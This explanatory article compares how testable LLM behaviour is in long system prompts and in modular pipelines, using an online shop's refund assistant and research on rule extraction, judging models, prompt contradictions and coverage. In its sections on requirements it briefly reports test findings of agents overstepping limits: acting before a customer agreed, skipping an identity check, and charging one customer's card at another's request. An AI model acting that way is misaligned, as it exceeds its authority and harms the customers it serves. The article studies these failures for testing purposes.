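# Testing Behaviour Specified in Long System Prompts Compared with Modular LLM Pipelines

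## The two designs and what makes behaviour testable

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Companies build customer-service assistants, coding tools and search products on these models, and control them largely through instructions in ordinary language. The main place for these instructions is the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's message in every conversation or task. Developers intend the system prompt to persist across conversations and to take priority over conflicting user requests. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) treats this priority as part of what distinguishes system-level instructions.

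These texts can be long. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, examined 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. Most of the texts had leaked, so the figures are rough, but prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words and those for coding agents 3,878. In 85 of the files, the text included both language telling the model to ask clarifying questions and language telling it not to. These passages need not contradict each other, but they give a tester something to check. The texts also change often. Across 12 dated releases of the prompt that Anthropic publishes for its Claude Sonnet models, each new release added or removed about 1,300 words on average. After every edit, someone has to check whether the product still behaves as it should.

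In a single-prompt design, a developer puts all the instructions in one system prompt for one model. A pipeline divides the task among several stages, each of which is a model call or a piece of code with its own input and output. An interface is the point where one stage's output becomes another's input. Engineers used to ordinary software tend to expect pipelines to be easier to test, and for language models they are partly right.

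### A refund assistant with 40 rules

An online shop's assistant might handle refund requests under 40 rules. The single-prompt version puts all 40 in one system prompt, and the model reads the customer's message, looks up the order, decides and replies. The pipeline version spreads the same rules over four model calls and adds code that checks the refund limit.

| Stage | Rules | Input | Output | Example of a rule |
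|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the request | 8 | Customer's message | Request type | A parcel both late and damaged counts as damaged |
| Retrieve order and policy | 10 | Request type, order number | Order record, policy text | For sale items, fetch the sale policy |
| Decide | 14 | Request type, order record, policy text | Approve, refuse or escalate, with amount and reason | Refuse change-of-mind returns after 30 days |
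| Limit check (code) | – | Decision and amount | The same decision, or "escalate" | No refund above $200 without a person's approval |
| Write the reply | 8 | Decision, amount and reason | Message to the customer | Never promise a payment date |

The $200 limit is also one of the 14 rules in the decide stage. The code enforces it again, whatever the model has decided.

### Why the same request can get different answers

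An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain the process with a refund-support agent much like this one. From everything in front of it, including the system prompt, the conversation and any retrieved documents, the model computes a score *z* for each token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

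*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that the developer chooses. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy case four actions compete, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities come to 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating to a person, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for denying the request. The software draws one of these at random in those proportions, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. About one run in 50 would therefore open with a denial, though nobody had changed the prompt or the message. At a temperature of 0.5 the lookup rises to 0.869 and the denial falls to 0.001. (Real models spread the name of an action over several tokens, but a difference in any of them can change the action.)

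Repeating a test often gives different outputs even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that sending one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to the same model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The variation arose because the server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Rounding then makes the totals differ in their last digits, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 completions were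 identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best repeatable version took 42 seconds, compared with the usual 26.

A team that rents a model through a provider usually can't control any of this. But as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out, regression suites rely on the assumption that the same prompt gives the same output at temperature zero.

One passing run is therefore weak evidence, and the useful measure is how often a behaviour meets its requirement. Perfect repeatability would help with debugging, but it would only show how the system handles the exact wording tested, and the next customer will describe a broken kettle differently. The same applies to the pipeline, because its output can vary at each of its four model calls.

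### Three things that people call modular

Some "modular" prompts consist of text modules, which are blocks of instructions that people write separately and software joins into one prompt. In *Building scalable AI agents with modular prompt transpilation*, Mahesh (2026) recommends this approach from experience as a reliability engineer at Google. Teams keep text such as shared safety rules and tool instructions in separate files, and a build program compiles them into one prompt and catches missing files, undefined variables and circular references. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) assembles its prompt at run time by selecting the sections whose conditions hold, sorting them by priority and joining them.

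Claude's consumer apps may work similarly. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model on its *System prompts* page and acknowledges that other chats use other versions. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison questioned the model, which described a core prompt followed by blocks for the features switched on in that session. This evidence is only suggestive because it is a model's account of its own prompt.

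Text modules help people maintain a prompt. A team can own a file, review changes to it and stop five copies of the same policy from drifting apart. But the model still receives one continuous text. In *Instruction Bleed*, Lin and Liu (2026) write that a heading such as "Persona" is "not a namespace boundary", meaning that it does not isolate the text under it the way a namespace does in a programming language. Attention, the mechanism by which an LLM relates words to each other, can carry influence from any block to whatever follows, and Lin and Liu measured this interference in a working agent.

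Separate model calls do create a boundary. If the reply stage runs as its own call, the model that decides on the refund never receives the eight reply rules, so editing them cannot affect its decision on the same input. This property, called isolation, means that the probability of each output stays the same, though individual runs may still differ. A change to the classify stage can still alter what the decide stage receives, and if all four stages run on the same underlying model, an upgrade to that model changes all of them at once.

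Ordinary code gives the firmest boundary. The limit check compares a number with 200, and no prompt wording affects the comparison. An engineer can read the few lines of code and know the result for every possible amount, which nobody can do with an instruction to a model. A developer can also put this check behind the single prompt, provided that the refund goes through a function call that code can intercept. Hydari and Iqbal advise checking consequential actions this way before they run.

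### Controllability, observability and isolation

In software engineering, testability means how well a system lends itself to testing. *A survey on software testability* (Garousi, Felderer and Kılıçaslan, 2018) reviewed 208 papers and found two main families of definition, based on how easy tests are to carry out and how likely they are to expose an existing fault. A single-prompt assistant is easy to test in the first sense, because each test takes one message and one reply, but many such tests can still miss a fault. The surveyed papers most often named controllability and observability as the factors that affect testability.

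Controllability is the tester's ability to put a component into the situation a test needs. It covers both the component's input and its internal state, according to Briand's (2005) summary of the testing specialist Robert Binder's account. To check the 30-day rule in the pipeline, the tester gives the decide stage a request type of "changed mind" and an order record dated 31 days ago. In the single-prompt version, the tester can still replace the order database with a fake that returns a chosen date, but can only convey the request type through a message, which the model may not interpret as a change of mind. If the model reads the message as a complaint about damage, the test exercises a different rule without anyone noticing.

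Observability is the tester's ability to see what a part did. The developer can log the value passed at every interface in the pipeline, so a wrong refusal comes with a record of the request type, the policy text and the stated reason. The single prompt yields the final reply and any calls to outside tools. The developer can also ask the model to write down its classification, but nothing guarantees that the decision followed from it. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty in machine-learning systems generally, which often have no clean boundary where an engineer could inspect intermediate reasoning. The pipeline reduces this difficulty but doesn't remove it, because the decide stage is itself a single prompt with 14 rules.

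Isolation matters most when a rule is edited. In the single-prompt version, editing a rule about tone could in principle change any of the other 39 behaviours, so the tester has no structural reason to skip any of them in the next round of tests. In the pipeline, the same edit leaves the first three model calls and the limit check unchanged.

The three properties also depend on each other. *Testability*, a University of British Columbia course page, notes that isolating a unit achieves little if the tester cannot control it. If a supplier offers a pipeline as a sealed service that takes one message and returns one reply, its stages are isolated, but the customer cannot control their inputs or observe their outputs. The customer has to test it much like a single prompt, using only end-to-end tests, which run the whole system and judge only the final result.

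A few more terms from software testing apply to both versions:

| Term | Meaning | Example in the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Whatever decides whether an output passes a test | A script compares the refund with the price on the order |
| Coverage | The share of a stated set of things that the tests exercise | Tests that trigger 30 of the 40 rules cover 75% of them |
| Regression | Behaviour that met its requirement before a change and meets it less often afterwards | Correct refusals of late returns fall from 99 runs in 100 to 90 |
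| Failure attribution | Identifying the instruction, stage or interaction that caused a failure | A wrong refusal goes back to the classify stage, which labelled a broken kettle "changed mind" |
| Assurance | Justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave as required in use | Test results, live monitoring and the limit check together support the claim that the assistant does not overpay |

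Dividing a system into modules does not by itself supply an oracle, meaning a way to decide whether an output is correct. The $200 limit can be checked exactly in either design, but a person or a judging model still has to decide whether a reply sounds sympathetic, and two people may disagree.

### Parnas on modules

People hoped that dividing a system would make it easier to test long before LLMs existed. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, quotes a 1970 textbook's claim that engineers could test each module independently and trace errors to particular modules. Parnas observed that such accounts usually gave no advice on how to divide a system into modules, and tried to provide some.

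The example in the paper is a program that builds an index. It reads lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints the rotations in alphabetical order. Most programmers would make each processing step (input, rotation, sorting and output) a module. All of those modules then depend on how the computer stores the lines in memory, so a new storage format means changing every one of them. Parnas's alternative gives storage to a single module, and the others fetch characters only by calling its functions, so the format can change without changes to the rest of the program. Parnas called this criterion information hiding, meaning that each module should hide one design decision, preferably a difficult one or one likely to change.

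The refund pipeline does poorly on that criterion. Parnas concluded that starting from a flowchart is "almost always incorrect", and the pipeline's sequence of classify, retrieve, decide and write is a flowchart. Although the stages are separate, all four would have to change if the shop began to sell subscriptions: classify would need a new request type, retrieve a new policy to fetch, decide new rules and write new wording. A design closer to Parnas's would put everything to do with eligibility in one module and let the others look up only whether an order qualifies.

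Even a better-divided pipeline would still lack the precise specifications that Parnas's program had. His storage module, for example, has a function that returns a given character of a given word in a given line. The answer is either right or wrong, so other programmers can rely on the function's description without reading its code. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) argues that machine-learned components lack such specifications, and contrasts an image-captioning system with tax software, which computes a tax either correctly or not. Without a specification, an engineer cannot deduce what two components will do together, or tell which is at fault when the result is bad. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) draws the further conclusion that improving one learned model in a system can fail to improve the system as a whole.

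The contrast is one of degree. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* concedes that plenty of ordinary software has only loose, informal documentation. The stages of the refund pipeline also differ in how fully they are specified. The limit check has a complete specification. The classify stage must return one label from a short list, so at least its interface is exact, even if people can disagree about which label a rambling complaint deserves. The reply stage returns free prose, and "a good reply" would have to be defined more specifically before anyone could test against it.

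## Turning instructions into requirements that can be checked

Before testing the refund assistant in either design, a tester has to turn its instructions into requirements that an output can pass or fail. This means splitting the prompt into individual rules, stating when each rule applies, choosing an oracle for it, and recording what the prompt doesn't specify.

### Splitting a prompt into single rules

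One sentence in a prompt often holds several rules. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts rules from the prompts and tool descriptions of three customer-service agents, which work for a fictional airline, shop and telecoms company. The airline's agent may cancel a reservation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason. The tool turns this policy into one test case for each of the four grounds, plus cases in which the agent must not cancel. In those cases, none of the four grounds can apply. If a tester picks a three-day-old booking that is business class, the agent is right to cancel it, so the test does not check whether the agent follows the prohibition.

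Each case is written in the Given–When–Then format, which software teams also use for ordinary requirements. "Given" describes the circumstances, "When" gives the request that triggers the rule, and "Then" states what the agent must, may or must not do. Filling in the "Given" makes the writer state when the rule applies.

A language model can do most of this work, but a person has to check the results. Human reviewers judged 88% of the 551 cases AgenTest produced to be correct. Of the 66 wrong ones, 30 stated rules with no support in the source, 19 contradicted the prompt or the tool documentation, and 17 dropped a condition. One of these let the agent compensate a gold member who had not complained. Extraction also varies from run to run, so the system in *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026), an industry report, merges the rules from several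 runs into a fuller list.

Duplicate requirements also need attention. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a similar tool, AgentPex, which sorts rules into categories such as output and workflow. An instruction not to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message can end up in both, in which case a single mistake lowers the agent's score twice.

### Three refund rules

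Three of the refund assistant's 40 rules show how much the work differs from rule to rule.

| | Late returns | Payment dates | Loyal customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | Refuse change-of-mind returns after 30 days | Never promise a payment date | Be generous with loyal customers |
| Given | The customer has changed their mind and the order is over 30 days old | The shop has approved a refund | The customer is "loyal" |
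| When | The customer asks for a refund | The customer asks when the money will arrive | The customer asks for a refund |
| Then | The assistant refuses | The reply commits to no date | The assistant is "generous" |
| Oracle | Code | Judging model | None yet |
| Left unsaid | Whether the 30 days run from order or delivery | Whether "usually three to five days" is a promise | Who is loyal, and what they get that others don't |

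For late returns, the tester supplies an order dated 31 days ago, and a script checks that the assistant issues no refund. The tester should also include orders dated 29 and 30 days ago, since mistakes are likely near the limit. Many rules can be checked this way. In AgenTest's basic round of tests, code could decide 492 of the 579 checks (85%) from tool calls and stored records.

The script has to examine the steps as well as the result. About 60% of AgenTest's runs with a confirmed fault ended with records that looked normal, for example because the agent had acted before the customer agreed. Sharma and colleagues used AgentPex to examine 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect outcome score, and found that 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. The most common violation, writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, may do no harm, so the figure makes the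 problem look worse than it is. AgentPex also detected another model skipping an identity check, which is more serious.

A script would be bad at detecting promised payment dates. If it searched for dates, it would flag "your order of 3 May" and miss "you'll have it by the weekend". A judging model can tell these apart, but someone still has to decide whether "refunds usually take three to five days" counts as a promise and include that decision in the judge's instructions.

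Nobody can test the loyalty rule as written, and giving it to a judging model would only hide the problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models OpenAI's published rules for its own models and asked them to judge 5,000 responses. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Most disagreements arose because the judges read the rules differently. For instance, one judge accepted a home-schooling science plan that omitted evolution, since nothing in the plan was false, while another considered the omission itself inaccurate. The researchers designed their scenarios to set values against each other, so agreement on everyday requests would probably be higher. The result still suggests an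 easy way to test a rule's wording, since a rule that two judges keep disagreeing about probably needs rewriting.

The industrial system mentioned above turns words such as "strong" or "instantly" into rules only if it can tie them to something measurable. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests breaking such words down, so that "helpful" might become replying within five seconds, giving steps the customer can act on, and avoiding jargon. The shop could similarly decide that customers with five orders in the past year have 45 days to return goods, which code could check. Some of the original meaning may be lost, since an assistant can reply quickly in plain words and still be no help. Only the shop can say whether the new rule is what it meant. Until it does, the loyalty rule should stay on the list, marked as untested.

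### Generating tests with PromptPex

AgentPex grew out of a tool for testing single prompts, which Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues (2025) describe in *PromptPex*. Their running example is a prompt that takes a sentence and one word from it and returns a tag for the word's part of speech.

PromptPex first has a model write an input specification, which describes what counts as valid input. For the tagging prompt, this requires the word to be a single word from the sentence. The term "single" doesn't appear in the prompt, so a developer who wanted to allow "ice cream" would discover the ambiguity just by reading the specification.

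PromptPex then extracts output rules, such as "return only the part of speech tag". Each rule has to be concrete and make sense on its own, and should describe the output rather than how to compute it. For every rule, PromptPex also writes an inverse rule that contradicts it. If the rule calls for one tag, the inverse might call for several. A model then writes tests for both versions, staying within the input specification. The inverse rules help it find awkward but valid inputs, such as a sentence containing "play", which can be a noun or a verb. PromptPex records which rule each test came from, so a developer who deletes a rule knows which tests to delete with it. The tool then runs the tests, and a judging model checks whether each output complies with the prompt.

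Sharma and colleagues tested PromptPex on 22 prompts, using gpt-oss and three small open models. For comparison, they asked GPT-5, which also writes PromptPex's tests, to write good tests directly from each prompt. PromptPex's tests produced more non-compliant outputs than the comparison tests on all four models. Tests from inverse rules produced non-compliant outputs more often than tests from ordinary rules, and the difference was largest on gpt-oss, the most capable of the four.

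To check the extraction, they asked a judging model whether each rule was really in the prompt, and on average 89% were. They also rebuilt each prompt from its extracted rules, compared how often the two versions failed, and got an agreement score of 96.8%. Two prompts can fail equally often on different tests, so this score is less impressive than it looks. The main comparison also has weaknesses. Each test ran only once per model, and tests were rated higher for producing more failures, so any false alarm from the judge improved a test's rating.

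PromptPex's most important limit is that it checks whether an output complies with the prompt, not whether it is correct. Its judge is given the prompt and the output but not the input. Suppose the refund assistant's classify stage receives "my parcel came a week late and the kettle is smashed" and returns "late". The judge would pass this output because it is one valid label, although the prompt's rule is that a parcel both late and damaged counts as damaged. A person has to add the right answer to the test to catch this mistake.

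Sharma and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with ordinary test code based on the extracted rules. For prompts that ask for free text, such as rewriting a paragraph more clearly, the code could only check superficial features, such as whether names were kept. PromptPex also doesn't handle multi-turn conversations, so it suits the classify stage better than the whole assistant.

### Recording what the prompt leaves unsaid

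In some of the worst failures, the agent breaks a rule that nobody wrote down. In an example from AgenTest, Alice, a customer, asks the airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation, and the agent adds it and charges Bob's credit card. The prompt required the agent to identify the user and the tool required a reservation number, but no written rule required the reservation to belong to the user. Quan and colleagues ran the agents on two recent models and counted each broken rule once. Unstated rules accounted for 45 of the 89 broken rules on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 44 of the 121 on Qwen-3.8-Flash.

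AgenTest finds such rules by asking a model what a business of this kind would normally expect. About a fifth of the cases it inferred this way were wrong, compared with none of those it took from tool definitions. AgentPex extracts only the requirements stated in the text, so it invents fewer, but it would not have caught the agent charging Bob.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified when it leaves out something essential, so that several inconsistent behaviours all satisfy it. They collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions, and wrote prompts that each stated only some of them. They then used Python scripts and judging models to check the outputs against every requirement, including those the prompt had omitted.

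In tests of GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather. Most refund rules are conditional, so a developer shouldn't count on the model to follow them if the prompt leaves them out.

Models are also more likely to stop meeting a requirement after an update if the prompt doesn't state it. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, accuracy fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write skimmable text, and a team that hadn't listed skimmability as a requirement would have had no test for it.

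Stating every requirement in the prompt can make a model less likely to meet each one. When a prompt stated a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements in one prompt, GPT-4o averaged 85.0% and Llama 79.7%. Newer models may cope better with long lists, so these figures don't show how well a current model would follow the refund assistant's 40 rules. They are still a reason to keep the list of requirements to test separate from the prompt. Yang and colleagues recommend checking every known requirement after each change of prompt or model, including those that the prompt omits because the model already meets them. For the refund assistant, "the order must belong to the customer who is asking" belongs on that list even if the order-lookup tool enforces it.

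### Checking a judging model against people

A judging model makes two kinds of mistake, and they distort a pass rate in different directions. Its sensitivity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of unacceptable outputs that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 95% of the refund assistant's replies really avoid promising a date, this judge will pass about 87% of them:

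0.9 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.87

If only half the replies are acceptable, it will pass 60%. A fall of 45 points in real behaviour would therefore look like a fall of 27. Lee and colleagues recover the true rate *θ* from the judge's pass rate *p* with a formula that dates from 1978:

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With *p* = 0.87 this gives 0.57 / 0.6, or 0.95.

To find the two error rates, the team compares the judge's verdicts with people's labels for a set of outputs. This takes many labels. With 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable examples, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 100% for the true rate in this case, however many new replies the judge assesses. If the same people had labelled 200 of the assistant's replies instead, the interval would have been about 92% to 98%. A better split of the labels would narrow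 the first interval a little. Because most replies are acceptable here, the judge's mistakes on acceptable ones matter most, and the paper's rule of thumb gives about four acceptable examples for each unacceptable one.

Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two chatbot answers is better. None of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough to beat using the labels directly, though a judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. But calibrating a judge lets a team reuse the labels for the next version of the prompt, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. A new style of reply could change those rates, so it is worth labelling a few new examples for each version.

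Judging models do better on narrow questions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared them with human annotators on 200 samples of coding agents' work. The models agreed closely with the annotators on specific checks, such as those on file reading, but struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions overall, which required tracking every action through a long log. This is a reason to give the judging model one rule at a time.

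A team also has to decide whose labels to use. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores with two sets of human ratings of the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The two groups seem to have valued different things, because the crowdworkers' combined ratings were too reliable for noise to explain the gap. For the refund assistant, a team that claims its judge "agrees with humans" should specify whether those humans were the shop's policy staff or its customers.

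Agreement among several judging models is no substitute for checking them against human labels. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models rated answers about European human-rights cases. On comprehensiveness, they agreed with each other much more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is complete agreement), yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the human average. Part of the reason must be that the humans agreed so little, which makes their average a poor target. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that errors in human labels carry over into the estimate of the judge's accuracy, so at least two people should label some of the same examples.

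### Finding contradictions before any run

Some faults are visible in the text of a prompt, and a team can look for them without running anything. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, examined the system prompts of three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Mason divided Claude Code's prompt, which ran to 1,490 lines in early 2026, into 56 blocks. Each block received labels for its topic and for whether it required, forbade, advised or merely informed. Five rules then defined what to look for between blocks:

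- one block requires what another forbids
- two blocks cover the same ground in different words
- the text leaves it unclear which instruction has priority
- one block silently depends on another
- the same text appears twice

Checking every pair of blocks against every rule would take about 15,680 comparisons. Skipping pairs with nothing in common reduced this to between 100 and 200.

Mason identified 21 patterns of interference. Four were direct contradictions in which a general section told the model to "ALWAYS use" a to-do list tool called TodoWrite, while the instructions for saving and submitting code said "NEVER". Another 13 were restrictions repeated in two or three places with slightly different wording. These did no immediate harm, but someone could later edit one copy and forget the others. The remaining four involved unclear priorities or hidden dependencies. Mason judged that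 a program that compared the labels could detect 20 of the 21 without using a language model. The exception arose because a planning mode restricted the file-editing tools while a general rule prohibited editing files through the command line, which left a gap that neither passage mentioned.

Those 21 patterns are both the study's findings and the reference answers for checking them. Nobody else labelled the prompt, so there is no way to tell how many problems the method would miss or falsely report elsewhere. A contradiction in the text may also never affect behaviour if the model reliably picks the sensible reading.

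In a second method, Mason asked a series of models to read all three prompts and note anything interesting, and they made 152 observations. The best concerns Gemini CLI, whose prompt consists of text modules. One of its tools saves a user's preferences. When a conversation grows too long, a model with a separate prompt compresses it into a summary with fixed fields, which is the agent's only memory from then on. The summary has no field for saved preferences, so compression discards them. Each part follows its own instructions, so a test of either part alone would pass. By February 2026, Google had fixed a related fault that sent compression into an endless loop, but the summary still had no field for preferences.

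Mason suggests that the kind of fault depends on a prompt's structure. Claude Code's single long prompt had contradictions between sections that seemed to have grown separately. Gemini CLI's faults arose between modules that each worked on their own. Codex CLI's short, plain prompt had the fewest problems, but it was also meant to do less. The idea is plausible, but it rests on one prompt per structure. Claude Code's prompt was also five to six times as long as the other two, and ten models read it, compared with two for Codex CLI and three for Gemini CLI.

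In October 2026 Mason published corrections after an outside review. Only the Claude Code search had continued until three models in a row voted to stop. The other two stopped at the first such vote, although the first version had said that all three followed the same rule. Mason had also recorded no verdicts on individual findings, and the models could not confirm one another's findings because each was told not to repeat earlier ones. The corrections therefore withdrew the claim that human review and agreement between models guarded against invented findings. Because of the same instruction, Mason now treats the claim that different models notice different kinds of problem as a hypothesis. The corrections did not change the 21 patterns, but nobody knows how many of the 152 observations are correct.

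Rules that are precise enough can be checked more formally. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) converts policy documents into rules with explicit conditions and exceptions, then uses a logic solver to find cases where one rule requires what another forbids. If the refund prompt said "escalate every complaint about damaged goods" and "approve refunds under $20 without escalating", the solver would find that the rules conflict when a customer complains about a broken $15 mug. It could not check a vague instruction such as "be generous". Testing how rules behave in combination is a larger task that belongs with measuring coverage.

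### What a pipeline adds and what it costs

A pipeline makes some requirements easier to write because its interfaces can have types, which are fixed formats that code can enforce. If the classify stage returns anything but a listed label, code can reject it before it reaches the next stage. The tester can also write reference answers for intermediate steps. For the message about the late parcel and smashed kettle, the right label is "damaged", and a script can check whether the classify stage returned it. This provides the correctness check that PromptPex lacks, as long as someone has written down the answer.

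Single-prompt agents can also produce output that code can check. AgenTest tested agents that each ran on one system prompt, and code could decide 85% of the basic checks because every refund or booking change went through a tool call with named fields. A pipeline also lets testers see steps that involve no tool call, such as how the assistant understood the request.

The pipeline needs a specification and labels for every stage. For 200 test messages, the single prompt needs 200 expected outcomes. The pipeline needs those plus 200 request types and 200 sets of records and policies that the retrieve stage should have fetched. People have to label the request types, and a message such as "the kettle isn't what I expected" could mean a fault or a change of mind. Once the request type is known, code can often work out which records and policies should have been fetched. Both designs still need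 a calibrated judge for the final reply.

Some of the new requirements cover things that don't matter to customers. If the classify stage labels a parcel "late" when the reference answer is "damaged", it fails its test, but the customer loses nothing if the shop refunds both in full. The team has to decide whether to fix such errors. It also has to revisit the labels whenever an interface changes. For example, if the shop adds "subscription" as a request type, some messages' existing labels will no longer be correct. The team also needs to specify what passes between stages. Otherwise, each stage can meet its own specification while the system as a whole loses information, as happened to the saved preferences in Gemini CLI.

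## Measuring what a test suite covers

Once a team has tests for its requirements, it needs to know what those tests leave out. Programmers usually find out with a tool that records which parts of a program ran during testing. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that ran. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes at the program's decision points that occurred. An if-statement, for example, has two possible outcomes, "yes" and "no".

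A tester learns almost nothing about a prompt from these measures. The code around the single-prompt refund assistant loads the system prompt, adds the customer's message, calls the model and carries out any tool calls. One ordinary refund request could run most of that code even though only a few of the 40 rules apply to it. No tool could record which rules ran either, because the model processes the whole prompt on every call, including the rules that don't apply. The tester has to count something else, such as rules, pairs of rules, kinds of input or, in a pipeline, the paths a request can take.

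### Rules and pairs of rules

A test exercises a rule when it creates the circumstances in which the rule applies. Counting the rules exercised is easy if each test is labelled with the rule it came from, as in PromptPex, the tool by Sharma and colleagues. A stricter count also requires a near miss for each rule, such as a change-of-mind return on day 29, to check that the assistant doesn't refuse valid requests. Almost any reply complies with a standing prohibition such as "never promise a payment date", so a test exercises that rule only when the customer asks when the money will arrive.

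Rule coverage describes which rules the tester meant to exercise. If a single-prompt assistant misreads the message, the test counts towards the wrong rule. The pipeline's log would show the misreading, but not which of the decide stage's 14 rules the model then applied.

Some failures appear only when two rules apply together. Suppose the shop accepts returns of sale items for 14 days instead of the usual 30. The assistant might handle sale items and late returns correctly in separate tests, yet accept a change-of-mind return of a sale item on day 20. With *n* rules there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 40 rules make 780 pairs.

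| Part of the system | Rules | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 8 | 28 |
| Retrieve | 10 | 45 |
| Decide | 14 | 91 |
| Write the reply | 8 | 28 |
| All four stages, counting only pairs within a stage | 40 | 192 |
| Single prompt | 40 | 780 |

In the pipeline, no model call includes both rules from any of the other 588 pairs. The number of three-rule groups that can appear together in one call falls even more sharply, from 9,880 to 596. But rules in different stages can still interact through the messages passed between stages. The sale-item failure could happen this way if the retrieve stage fetches the ordinary policy and the decide stage applies it as written.

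The work needed to test those 588 pairs depends on how much information each interface carries. The classify stage can influence later stages only through the label it sends. If the shop uses five labels, the tester can run the later stages' tests with each one, however many rules the classify stage contains. The decide stage also sends a reason in free text, and nobody can list every possible reason. If a reason mentions that refunds usually take five days, the reply stage may promise a refund within five days. Even thorough tests of each stage can therefore be inadequate for the whole system.

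The single prompt's 780 pairs of rules don't each need a separate test. Many pairs are unrelated, and Mason's search for contradictions in Claude Code's prompt skipped such pairs. One conversation can also trigger several rules. If each test triggers ten of the 40 rules, each rule is tested with nine others at a time. Testing it with all 39 others takes at least five tests, so covering every pair takes at least 20 tests in total. The drawback is that a failure could come from any of the ten rules in a test.

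Pair coverage also misses one kind of interaction. Lin and Liu's work on interference suggests that a rule's mere presence in the prompt may affect the answer to a request the rule doesn't apply to.

### Kinds of input

Customers also differ in ways that no rule mentions. A tester can describe each request by a few factors, such as its type, the age of the order, the amount, the customer's tone and whether the item was on sale. Five types, three ages, three amounts, three tones and two sale statuses give 270 combinations.

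Combinatorial testing is a method for choosing among them. The tester picks a number *t* and makes sure that, for any *t* factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. With *t* = 2 this is called pairwise testing. Here is a small example for the refund assistant:

| Test | Reason for return | Age of order | Item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Damaged | Up to 30 days | Sale |
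| 2 | Damaged | Over 30 days | Full price |
| 3 | Changed mind | Up to 30 days | Full price |
| 4 | Changed mind | Over 30 days | Sale |

Four of the eight possible requests are enough to cover every pair of values, because any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. These four tests would miss a fault that affects only damaged sale items over 30 days old, because that fault needs three conditions at once. For the larger set of 270 combinations, 15 well-chosen tests cover every pair.

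A covering array is a table of tests in which every combination of values for any *t* factors appears at least once. A tutorial from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2019), writes it as CA(*N*, *vᵏ*, *t*), for *N* tests of *k* factors with *v* values each. In the tutorial's example, ten effects can each be on or off, which gives 1,024 possible tests. There are 120 ways to choose three effects and eight settings for each choice, making 960 three-way combinations. Each test contains 120 of these combinations, so a small number of tests can cover them all. An article by NIST researchers in LogiGear Magazine covers them with 13 tests.

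A team can also measure the coverage of a suite it built some other way. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to calculate the share of *t*-way combinations that any set of tests covers. If the refund team had only tests 1 and 4 from the table, it would have covered six of the 12 pairs of values and could see that it had never tried a full-price item.

### How many conditions a failure needs

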